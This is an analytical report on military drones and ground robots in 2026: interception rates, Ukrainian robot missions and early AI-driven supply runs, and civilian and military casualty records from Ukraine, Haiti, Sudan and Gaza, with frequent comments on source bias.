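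Ukraine's drones do little better against strong defences. RUSI researchers found that about 10% reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukrainian planners have improved results by choosing sites without air defences, and sites with flammable material, where a few drones can cause much greater damage. They also plan routes carefully. Some drones follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences, according to CSIS, and one operator described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. A successful strike therefore depends heavily on planning before take-off, most of it done by people.

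Ukraine's interception rates in 2026 varied a great deal with the type of drone:

| Period in 2026 | Drones | Number launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 May | Attack drones of various types | 1,567 | 94% |
| October | All Shahed types | 6,473 | 75% |
| October | Ordinary Shaheds only | — | 89% |
| October | Jet-powered Shaheds only | — | 66% |
| 29 October–4 November | Lancets and Molniyas near the front | 7,947 | 91% |
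| 22–28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 77% |
| 22–28 November | Ordinary Shaheds and decoys | About 800 | 91% |

The May figures come from the Kyiv Independent and the October figures from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The front-line week comes from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), and the last two rows from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. All the figures originate with the Ukrainian armed forces, which have an obvious reason to report success. The method of counting decoys also varies, so comparisons within one period are more reliable than comparisons between periods.

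In October, 34% of the jet-powered Shaheds got through Ukraine's defenses, compared with 11% of the ordinary ones. The difference seems to come mostly from speed. Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some of the jet-powered drones fly too fast for their interceptor drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Russia launched five times as many jet-powered drones in July as in June, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (2026). By late November, they made up nearly 60% of the drones Russia launched and almost four-fifths of those that got through.

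The advantage of jet-powered drones is shrinking, though. Ukraine's interception rate for them was 55% in September, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, and 77% by late November. Zoria also reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions, according to Russian documents described by President Zelensky.

### How numbers make up for losses

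An army can accept a very low hit rate if it launches enough drones. In the front-line week shown in the table, Ukraine stopped 91% of the Lancets and Molniyas, but 722 still got through, about 100 a day. A basic Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone, cost about $1,500 in May. If Molniyas got through at the average rate, each arrival cost Russia about $16,500, less than half the price of a Shahed, so the attacks were still affordable.

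When defences stop nearly all drones, a small change in their success rate greatly changes how many get through. If they stop 94%, 6 in 100 get through, and if they stop 83%, 17 do, almost three times as many. At the 5% rate of the June night, an attacker would need to aim 45 drones at one target for a 90% chance of at least one hit, which would cost about $1.6 million at $35,000 each. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, told Breaking Defense (2026) that cheap interceptors make sense partly because "there will always be more" drones.

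In theory, producing more drones could increase hits as much as guidance software does. Ukraine's procurement agency signed contracts for 54% more FPV drones in 2026 than in all of 2025, and deliveries rose nearly 3.7-fold, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). If hits equal the number of drones sent multiplied by the chances of arriving and hitting, 3.7 times as many drones with a 15% hit rate would score about as many hits as the original number with a 55% hit rate.

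The number of available operators also limits how many drones an army can fly. Ukrainian crews find far more targets than they can hit, according to RUSI. Russia planned to recruit large numbers of students as drone operators but reached only 16% of its target in four months, a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent. Terminal guidance eases this shortage as well as raising the hit rate. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS, so an army can fly more drones with the people it already has.

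Defenders also benefit from combining large numbers of drones with software. Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 Russian uncrewed aircraft in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. After an operator picks the target, one new system automates 95% of the process from launch to the destruction of a Shahed. The Sting, a widely used interceptor, costs about $2,300, roughly a fifteenth as much as the drone it destroys.

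## Ground robots in combat in Ukraine

Ground robots carry far more than FPV drones but move much more slowly. A TerMIT can haul about 300 kg, at least a hundred times the payload of an FPV drone, but it travels at about 10 km/h and has to cross every ditch on its way. Its combat record is therefore a good test of how useful a heavy payload is on a slow vehicle.

Ukrainian forces carried out over 2,900 missions with ground robots in November 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). In October 2026 they recorded 31,398, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

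| Month | Missions | Units using ground robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 2,900 | 67 | About 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 | — | — |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | — | — |

Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) lists the ministry's monthly totals for 2026, and Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) gives the unit numbers for January and May. Missions per unit hardly changed between January and May, so the growth came from more units using robots, or at least reporting that they did. In December 2025 the military's battle-management system, Delta, began awarding points for verified supply and evacuation missions, and units can exchange the points for equipment. In two weeks 82 units joined,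 according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. Better record-keeping may therefore account for part of the jump from November to January, but it can hardly explain a further fourfold rise by October.

Almost none of the work that ground robots do in Ukraine is fighting. In July 2026 Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of Tencore, which makes the TerMIT, said that "a very small number" of its robots had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Tencore had delivered more than 4,000 robots by then. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, Bidochko reports. At the same proportions, the entire army would have carried out about 650 combat missions in October, alongside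 its 31,398 supply and evacuation missions. The true number is probably lower, because this brigade is a pioneer of robot attacks.

The ministry's page describes the missions as "combat and logistical" and lists their tasks as delivering ammunition, logistics and evacuating casualties. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, however, attributes all of March's 9,000 missions to vehicles with explosives, machine guns or other weapons.

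Supply robots mostly reduce harm to the side that uses them. Bidochko cites a 2024 model by the Ukrainian General Staff in which systematic use of ground robots cut losses in the supported units by up to 30%. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but across the army they account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

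### Slow vehicles under fast drones

Low speed makes a ground robot easy to steer from far away. RUSI found that a driver can cope with a two-second delay in the video when the robot moves at 12 to 15 km/h. In that time the robot travels 7 to 8 metres, while an FPV drone at 100 km/h would travel 56 metres and probably crash. Drivers can therefore work from the brigade's rear over a relayed link, and the robot needs very little intelligence of its own.

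But low speed also gives enemy drones plenty of time to find and hit a robot. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through the zone that drones watch, according to Bidochko. An FPV drone covers 20 km in 12 minutes, while a robot at 12 km/h needs 100 minutes. Real trips take far longer, because robots stop, hide and steer around craters. One Ukrainian unit's TerMIT spent 88.5 hours on the move in 18 sorties, or almost five hours each, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 km away, averaging 2 km/h over the round trip. An FPV drone hit the robot on the way, but the soldier survived.

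Ukraine loses many ground robots. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five, which the Lowy Institute attributes to Russian drones and rough terrain. In one rescue that Bidochko describes, the Russians destroyed six robots before a seventh, on a 64 km trip, brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days.

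Terrain is the other main limit on mobility. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that most ground robots have wheels or tracks, which are simple and cheap, but infantry can climb, jump and wade where such vehicles cannot go. A robot that works well in a town may fail in dense woodland. Ukrainian units sometimes get around this by using another machine to carry the robot. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed one with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. In the 3rd Army Corps' Operation Vivaldi, which began in March 2026, large bomber drones set down armed ground robots in front of or behind Russian positions.

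The robots also depend on a radio link, a satellite connection or a fibre-optic cable. Radio and cable fail for much the same reasons as on FPV drones. Many crews use Starlink satellite terminals, but Bidochko writes that these often lack the bandwidth for continuous video from a combat robot, and that Russia has been jamming their frequencies since mid-2026. A robot that loses its video may stop on an open road, where it is an easy target.

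### Attacks without infantry

The first Ukrainian attack to replace infantry entirely with robots took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. The Khartiia brigade of the National Guard sent mobile gun turrets, robots carrying explosives, and robots that lay and clear mines, supported by bomber, scout and FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024). Crews steered them from behind the front, and much of the difficulty was in keeping their radio frequencies apart. The brigade said the Russians mistook the operation for a full-scale offensive.

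How much harm the robots did there is hard to establish. The brigade's spokesman said it had "eliminated" 140 to 150 Russians since early December, but this count includes some wounded and covers all the fighting in its sector. Mappes, Evans and colleagues (2024) also relied on a brigade spokesperson in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024*, and could not say when the attack took place or which positions it destroyed. The Wall Street Journal watched the brigade's footage of what seems to be the same attack, although 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* dates it a year later. In the footage, a Russian FPV drone nearly destroyed a ground robot, and the robot fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. Soldiers who then went in to secure the position found dead Russians, but about 50 aerial drones also took part in the attack and could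 have killed them.

In April 2026 President Zelensky announced, without saying where, that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war. The 3rd Assault Brigade then said it had carried out the operation in summer 2025, according to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. Two deadly infantry assaults on the position had failed. The brigade then sent four robots, each carrying about 30 kg of explosive. The first blew up the entrance, and the second drove up to it and stopped. The Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender.

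According to Deccan Herald, video of the attack shows an aerial drone dropping a bomb to clear the way and two Russians walking out to the Ukrainian lines, so the surrender itself is fairly well supported. The brigade also claimed that nobody had taken a position and prisoners this way before, which Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko call "hard to corroborate" in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. The Lowy Institute thought the first recorded surrender to a ground robot probably came later, when three Russians gave themselves up near Lyman in January 2026. Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022.

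Remote control evidently mattered in the summer attack. The robots threatened the two men without putting more infantry at risk. The men lived because the people watching saw the cardboard, decided to stop, and kept the remaining robots from exploding.

An attack in Kupiansk in late February 2026 shows more clearly what a large payload can do. Russian soldiers were hiding and storing ammunition in a thick-walled school, and had hung nets over the windows to keep out FPV drones. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartiia Corps, a larger formation built around the Khartiia brigade, sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows. Two others then drove up to or into the building and exploded, which set off the stored ammunition and brought the school down. Kopach told the reporters that at least nine Russian soldiers were inside, and that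 an aerial drone killed one who crawled out.

One of the robots carried more than 500 pounds (about 230 kg) of explosive. By the cube-root rule, that charge produces a given blast pressure at four to six times the distance of an FPV drone's 1 to 3 kg charge. Even many FPV drones could not easily have done the same job, because the nets stopped them and the walls were thick. The robot's body mattered as much as the explosive, because it had to carry the weight to the wall. The operators also chose the weather and the target, and the Russians' own ammunition probably did part of the damage. Kopach is the only source for the deaths.

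By April 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot company said it had made more than 100 such attacks. It usually sent five or six explosive robots at once, along with others carrying guns. Sometimes the Russians mistook the robots for advancing infantry and left their positions, so an attack could succeed without killing anyone.

### The attack by 28 robots

The largest known attack of this kind apparently failed. On 1 November 2026 a pro-Russian blogger posted footage of Ukrainian ground robots under attack near Lyman. A Russian channel later counted 28 robots, of which it said 18 carried a pair of single-shot grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) stresses that the number and the outcome were unconfirmed, and that the Ukrainian command had not commented by 6 November. Sources differ on whether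 the attack took place on 28 October or a day or two later.

The journalist David Axe is more confident, calling it the largest confirmed attack with ground robots in the war in an article that appeared in Ukrainian as *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026). The Russians seem to have spotted the vehicles from far off and stopped them mainly with FPV drones. The footage does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack, but it is an edited Russian film and would naturally leave out any that did.

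The Russian film and the claims about it are weak evidence on numbers, but the outcome is plausible. Robots like these cost roughly $10,000 to $30,000 each. If Russian FPV drones cost about $500 and hit 15% of the time, like those of ordinary Ukrainian crews, one hit costs about $3,300. A defender who sees the robots coming can therefore afford several hits on each.

Sending more robots did not solve the problem, either. If each of the 28 had an independent one-in-five chance of arriving, as in the officer's bad conditions, five or six should have arrived, and the chance that none did would be only 0.2%. If all of them really failed, they almost certainly failed for a shared reason. The most likely reason is that a single scout drone can see a whole group of vehicles in the open and call in attacks on all of them.

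The Lyman attack took place in daylight, according to Axe, whereas the robots in Kupiansk came at night in a snowstorm that kept Russian drones away. RUSI reports that Ukrainian assaults usually begin in bad weather or at times of day when thermal cameras work poorly. During Operation Vivaldi, the corps also jammed Russian drones while its robots advanced. Planning and weather therefore probably explain more of the difference between Kupiansk and Lyman than the machines do.

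Axe thinks a later attack might succeed, since Ukraine builds such robots cheaply and in large numbers. It would have a better chance under jamming or fog. Against drones in clear weather, however, sending more robots mostly gives the defender more targets, unless the defender runs out of drones or pilots.

### Holding a position

Ground robots can hold a position longer than small aircraft can. An FPV drone's battery lasts for one short flight, whereas a parked robot uses little power and can keep a gun ready for a day or two.

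Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps says that one of its robots, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, defended a road intersection for 45 days in 2025 against repeated Russian assaults. Aerial drones watched the area continuously and relayed what they saw to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Every two days the robot drove to a crew about 4 km behind the front for fresh batteries, ammunition and servicing, according to TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026). At 12 to 15 km/h, the round trip alone would take over half an hour, leaving the intersection without a robot during that time.

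The episode still shows that a remote-controlled gun can block a road for weeks if people keep it supplied and Russian drones do not find it. Most robots last a much shorter time. Deccan Herald reports that they last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy detects and destroys them. A Ukrainian army spokesperson told reporters that there was "never enough" battery life or ammunition.

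Robert Tollast, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. An armed robot at a crossroads can stop people from crossing it, but it cannot search a cellar, dig a trench or guard prisoners. Soldiers still had to go in after the robot attack near Lyptsi. RUSI's study of Ukrainian assault units also concludes that "the infantry hold ground". It describes a narrower job for armed robots, firing at the defenders while soldiers approach. Any weapon that keeps firing from the open is likely to be attacked, so commanders would rather risk a robot there than a gun crew.

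### The first missions driven by AI

Until 2026, people steered almost all ground robots for the whole trip. RAND notes that a robot becomes much more expensive if it carries the computers it needs to drive itself across a battlefield, and needs a radio link again if those computers are elsewhere.

Two Ukrainian units have each claimed the world's first combat mission with an AI-driven ground robot. The Lava regiment's claim became public in late October 2026. Software drove its robot for 93% of a 20 km supply run and an operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to *93% of route without operator*. Another robot had travelled the route beforehand, scanning it with lasers to build a 3D model. The supply robot followed this model, using cameras to recognise the road and avoid obstacles. Later reports, including UA.News's, omit that an operator drove part of the route.

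The Achilles brigade and Tencore published their claim a month later, but their mission took place earlier, in late August. TerMITs with a module called AI KIT took 17 hours to complete the route, Tencore told Militarnyi (*Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). Away from roads, the software looks for a passable path or the tracks of other vehicles. It classes objects as obstacles by their size and general character, without needing to identify them as fallen trees or wrecked cars, for example. If the robot loses both its link to the operator and its satellite positioning, it continues according to rules that people set beforehand.

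Achilles was first by date. The American company Forterra (2026) announced in July that 105 of its "autonomous" Lancer vehicles had already completed more than 1,100 missions in Ukraine, which complicates both claims. Those missions averaged less than 4 km, with loads of about 320 kg. Forterra did not say in its press release how much of the driving the software did, and a person can steer a vehicle that has autonomous driving software. Who was first depends on how much of a trip software must drive for the trip to count as autonomous.

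The main practical gain from autonomous driving is that fewer robots get stranded. An Achilles operator explained in LB.ua's *Українські військові випробували НРК з автономним керуванням ШІ під час бойової операції* (2026) that robots may stop in dangerous places when the video link fails, and that crews then lose them. Missions can last up to a day and a half, so the link has plenty of time to fail. Autonomous driving also frees the operator to watch for mines and drones. The Lava regiment wants one person to eventually supervise several robots.

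Navigation software does little to protect robots from drones, which apparently stopped the 28 robots near Lyman, unless it drives faster or hides the robot better than a person would. It is also still rare. Tencore had supplied just over 20 AI KIT modules by November 2026 and was preparing 210 more, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026). Together they would equip fewer than 6% of the robots the company had delivered by July. Its engineers were still training the software to identify objects on the route and estimate whether they might be mines.

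In both Ukrainian missions, software steered the robot, and neither unit reported that the software chose a target or fired a weapon. Ukrainian commanders of armed ground robots have been wary of letting it do either. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the 2025 attack that ended in the surrender, wants a person to make the final decision and doubts that software could reliably tell friend from foe. Another Ukrainian official told reporters that civilians, including children and elderly people, still live in the areas where these robots operate.

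## Who is killed and wounded: military and civilian casualty records

Flying drones kill and wound far more people than ground robots do. They cause most of the casualties among soldiers in Ukraine, and in 2026 they caused most of the civilian deaths that the United Nations verified in Sudan.

The people who keep these records have different methods and interests. An army counts the enemy soldiers it hits and benefits from a high total. United Nations monitors publish only the reports of civilian harm they can verify, so their totals are minimums. Human rights groups usually combine interviews with data from local organisations. The published totals sort casualties by type of weapon, but not by whether a person or a program steered it. They can therefore support the weak claim, that robots with little intelligence can do great harm, but are of little use for testing the strong claim.

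### Soldiers in Ukraine

Politico's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of the deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Latvia borders Russia and supports Ukraine. Its analysts are unlikely to have access to Russian field hospitals, so the estimate probably draws heavily on Ukrainian reports. But the share of casualties caused by drones is easier to estimate than the total number of casualties, because records from a few hospitals can show roughly what wounded most of the patients.

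Drone casualties are also hard to separate from others. Scout drones find many of the soldiers whom artillery then hits, and those soldiers are counted as artillery casualties. Conversely, Jajcay's FPV team mostly attacked targets that other weapons had already hit, so some soldiers may be recorded as drone casualties although a mortar wounded them first.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry said on 17 July 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers since the start of the year (Hodunova, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, 2026). Soldiers made up fewer than one in five of the more than one million targets that the ministry counted as verified hits. The others included vehicles, air defence systems, jamming equipment, command posts and other drones. Monthly hits nearly doubled, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.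 Ukraine bought many more drones in those months and fitted more of them with terminal guidance, and either change could have caused the rise.

The ministry is a party to the war, and a high count helps it keep up morale and justify spending on drones. Units also earn points for confirmed hits. This encourages crews to film every strike, which improves the record, but also to claim doubtful hits. Video can show a soldier falling without showing whether he died, and two units may claim the same man. The count leaves out light wounds, which the Latvian estimate presumably includes.

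If drones caused 70 to 80% of Russian casualties, the ministry's count of 193,500 drone casualties would imply between 242,000 and 276,000 from all weapons by 17 July, or about 1,200 to 1,400 a day. Including light wounds would raise the total. Either Russia's losses were that heavy, or drones caused more than 80% of them, or the ministry's count is too high. The ministry also says that drones hit about 90% of the Russian targets Ukraine strikes, but that figure includes vehicles and equipment as well as people.

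Drones also seem to have made wounds deadlier. Paul Heslop, who advises the United Nations on mine clearance in Ukraine, said in an interview for UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield* that about one in four combat casualties normally dies, but in Ukraine about three in four now do. This is an experienced observer's impression rather than a count. His job gives him no obvious reason to favour either army, though he works alongside the Ukrainian authorities.

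A change that large is surprising because the explosives are mostly old. Heslop says drones increasingly deliver ordinary mortar rounds, grenades and rocket-propelled grenades, with much greater precision than before. A grenade from a drone releases no more energy than one a soldier throws, but the drone can place it next to a man in a trench, and its operator can watch him afterwards and send another. Drones also make it hard to reach the wounded. Near Pokrovsk a ground robot needed 12 hours to bring back one soldier, and many wounds that a surgeon could treat in the first hour or two will kill over that time.

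If Heslop is roughly right, much of the added lethality comes from accurate delivery and constant observation, and hardly any from larger charges. Most of that accuracy comes from people watching video. The machine mainly keeps a camera in the air above a place where no human observer could survive for long.

### Civilians in Ukraine

The best civilian figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), which is not a party to the war. It verified 1,396 civilian deaths and 7,978 injuries in the first half of 2026, 37% more than a year earlier (*Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). By the end of October, the total for the year had reached 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries, 63% more than in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

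The mission revises its totals as it verifies more cases. It first reported 274 deaths for May 2026 and had raised the number to 282 by July, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026). Its figures for areas under Russian occupation are probably less complete. Only 64 of the 2,037 casualties it first reported for May were in occupied territory. Russia reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on Russian soil in the first half of the year. Like Ukraine's count of Russian soldiers, these figures come from a government at war.

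Short-range drones, including FPV drones, killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine between January and June 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured in the same months of 2025 (Farge, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, 2026). They caused about 30% of all civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, although they threaten only the land near the front.

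The mission's first figures for May show how the other weapons compare. The last column is calculated from them.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of all casualties | Share of those hit who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 115 | 803 | 45% | 13% |
| Short-range drones | 64 | 539 | 30% | 11% |
| Aerial bombs | 57 | 179 | 12% | 24% |
| Artillery and rockets | 28 | 208 | 12% | 12% |
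| Mines and leftover explosives | 10 | 34 | 2% | 23% |

These numbers come from UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Aerial bombs killed almost as many civilians as short-range drones, although they hit fewer than half as many people. Many are glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs with wings and a satellite guidance kit. Crewed aircraft release them from a safe distance, and they glide to fixed coordinates. They typically weigh hundreds of kilograms, so one can bring down part of a block of flats, while an FPV drone's charge usually cannot. Payload probably explains most of the difference in the last column. Where people are when the weapon arrives also matters, since a bomb may hit a family asleep indoors.

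By October, glide bombs were causing almost as many civilian casualties as short-range drones, 18% of the total compared with 19%. They killed 92 civilians that month, twice as many as in September, and wounded 331, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of all civilian casualties.

Short-range drones killed or wounded about 450 of October's 2,353 civilian casualties, almost as many as the average of about 475 a month in the first half of the year. Their share fell from 30% to 19% because missiles, long-range drones and bombs killed or wounded many more civilians than before.

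Whether glide bombs count as robots is partly a matter of definition. Much like an original Shahed, a glide bomb steers itself to fixed coordinates, but it has no engine, a pilot carries it most of the way, and it has no camera or link to an operator in flight. Artillery and ballistic missiles are even less like what people usually call robots, and they also killed many civilians. HRMMU's "long-range" category combines missiles with drones, so its figures don't show how many people Shaheds killed.

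According to Interfax-Ukraine, on 2 December 2026 a missile reportedly killed six people at a bus station in Kharkiv, and a glide bomb killed five in a residential building in Zaporizhzhia. The day before, a drone or debris from one fell in front of a high-rise in Kyiv, and residents saw bodies nearby. The uncertainty about the debris matters for the comparison with interception rates, because a drone that air defences shoot down over a city can still kill people on the ground.

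Small drones do a different kind of harm from heavy bombs. Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, says that people near the front describe feeling "hunted" while shopping for food, cycling or walking their dogs. Both sides deny targeting civilians. But unlike a bomber crew releasing a glide bomb from far away, an FPV operator with a working video link can usually see whether the target is a soldier or someone on a bicycle. Precise guidance could protect civilians, but in these accounts it seems to have endangered them, because the operator chose to attack them or did not care who they were.

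### Quadcopters against gangs in Haiti

Haitian security forces began attacking criminal gangs with explosive quadcopters in March 2025, with support from Vectus Global, according to Reuters (2026). Vectus is an American private military company led by Erik Prince, who founded the security company Blackwater. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, an average of 8.8 per operation. The deadliest operation killed 57 people. An operation may involve several drones, so these figures don't show how many people each explosive charge killed.

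Operations nearly doubled, from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and 21 January. More than 40% of the deaths came in the last seven weeks of the count.

Human Rights Watch compiled the total from data collected by several sources. It also interviewed relatives, doctors and community leaders, and examined seven videos, four of which it could place in Port-au-Prince. In Ukraine, the army that flies the drones publishes the count and has an interest in a high one. In Haiti, the prime minister's office, the police and Vectus did not respond to requests for comment, so there is no official total for comparison. Human Rights Watch campaigns against unlawful killings, but its figure is a minimum based on other people's records.

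The number of people killed is much more certain than whether they were gang members or bystanders. According to the data, the dead included 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups and 17 children, together about 5% of the total. Residents of one gang-held neighbourhood told Human Rights Watch that they feared the gang would kill anyone it suspected of helping the police. Few people there can safely say who belonged to the gang, so the true share of bystanders may be higher.

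Where and when an operator attacks can affect who is killed. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, where a gang leader was preparing to hand out birthday gifts to children. It killed 10 people who had no part in the gang, including nine children aged 3 to 12. The operator either did not see the children on the live video or attacked anyway. The UN office in Haiti recorded another case in which a woman died in her home after two gang members took refuge there from a drone.

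The UN's *OHCHR / Haiti Gang Violence* records 5,519 people killed and 2,608 injured in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 15 January 2026. Drones caused a little over a fifth of these deaths, although the drone count differs slightly in dates and sources. More than 60% of the casualties came in security operations against gangs, according to Reuters' *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026). Drones can therefore account for at most about two-fifths of the people killed or injured in those operations. Gunfire, including from helicopters, probably hit most of the others. Firearms also caused about 90% of the killings by gangs.

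Later UN totals for killings in Haiti do not separate the people killed by drones. The UN recorded 1,642 killings in the first quarter of 2026, 1,408 in the second and 1,167 in the third, a total of 4,217 (The Rio Times, *Haiti Violence Kills 1,167 in Three Months*, 2026). For April to June, the UN Integrated Office in Haiti reported that security operations, some with explosive drones, caused more than 40% of all casualties. At least 95 of those victims had no links to gangs, and drones killed or injured nine of the 95, including six children.

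The same office's next report, for July to September, put the security forces' share at more than half and mentioned four people killed and 10 injured by explosive drones. Those figures probably cover only bystanders, as the spring figures do. If they covered everyone, the drone campaign would have nearly stopped, but it was still going in December. In both quarters, drones account for only about a tenth of the bystanders hurt in security operations, which suggests that bullets hit far more bystanders than drones did.

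The Haitian numbers can also be compared with those for the much larger Shaheds. By Ukraine's count, roughly 1,600 Shahed-type drones got through its defences in October 2026. Subtracting the shares for glide bombs and short-range drones leaves at most 63% of that month's civilian casualties, or about 1,480 people, that long-range weapons could have caused. Even if Shaheds caused all of these casualties and missiles caused none, each Shahed that got through killed or wounded fewer than one civilian on average.

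A Haitian operation killed almost nine people with far smaller machines. The UN total leaves out soldiers, and Russia aims many Shaheds at power plants and other sites with few people. Ukrainians also have sirens and shelters. In Haiti, operators flew at groups of people they could see, often in densely populated streets. The number of people near the explosion evidently mattered more than the size of the charge.

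### Drones in Sudan's civil war

Drone strikes have become the leading cause of civilian deaths in Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. The UN human rights office verified at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026 and attributed more than 1,630 of them, or 73%, to drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The office believes the true toll is considerably higher. It counts only cases it can verify, and fighting makes much of the country hard to reach.

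The drones' share was over 80% in the first half of the year and about 62% in the next four months. It is far above the share in Ukraine, where short-range drones caused 30% of civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 and long-range drones caused an unknown part of the rest. The share is probably higher in Sudan because its armies have fewer missiles and glide bombs, since their drones are unlikely to be more capable than Russia's. A weapon's share of casualties depends on which other weapons are used as well as on how deadly it is.

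Reach seems to be the main thing drones have added. The UN report found that drones let both sides attack far beyond the territory they control, according to Arab News' *Drones account for nearly three-quarters of Sudan war deaths this year*. In the first six months of 2026, the human rights office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 20 on civilian vehicles, 17 on fuel tankers and depots, and 16 on healthcare facilities. An attacker can hit a market without image recognition, since markets stay in the same place and fill up at known times.

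A single strike can account for a large share of the deaths. In the first three weeks of October, drones killed at least 306 people across Sudan, according to allAfrica. At least 139 of them died on 18 October, when a "double tap", a second strike on the same target, hit a truck in West Kordofan. A day later, an attack on a market and its surroundings in Abyei, a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, killed more than 80 people. Peacekeepers arrived to find every shop on fire, so part of the destructive energy came from the burning market.

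Civilians killed by drones are still a small share of the deaths in Sudan's war. The war killed at least 59,000 people in its first three years, according to an estimate by the conflict-data group ACLED cited in PBS's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1000 civilians in Sudan this year*. The UN's count of verified deaths excludes soldiers and people who die later because a strike has cut off their water, electricity or medical care.

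### Explosive vehicles in Gaza

The armed land robots with the largest payloads are probably the explosive-filled M113 troop carriers that Israel has used in Gaza. Reuters found that Israel used them widely in the weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. Based on the cabin space and the wreckage, three military experts estimated that each vehicle carried 1 to 3 tonnes of explosives, some of it probably a weaker commercial type. Two experts said such a vehicle could be nearly as powerful as a Mark 84, the 2,000-pound (about 900 kg) bomb that is the heaviest Israeli aircraft drop.

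A tonne of explosive is roughly a thousand times what a small FPV drone carries, and its blast reaches about ten times as far, because blast range grows with the cube root of the charge. The explosion could collapse a building of several storeys and scatter pieces of the vehicle over hundreds of metres. At one house Reuters visited, the blast had thrown one of the vehicle's tracks, which weigh hundreds of kilograms each, onto the roof of a multi-storey building.

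Reuters' analysis of satellite images found that about 650 buildings were destroyed in the Sabra and Tel-al-Hawa districts of Gaza City and the surrounding area between 1 September and 11 October 2025. The destruction cannot be attributed to the M113s alone, because Israeli aircraft bombed the same area and armoured bulldozers worked there. Reuters confirmed only two M113 explosions in detail and could not establish how many of the vehicles Israel used. Gaza's Civil Defence, which belongs to the Hamas-run administration, said that the army detonated hundreds of them from August to the ceasefire, as many as 20 a day. The Israeli military did not answer a question about the number.

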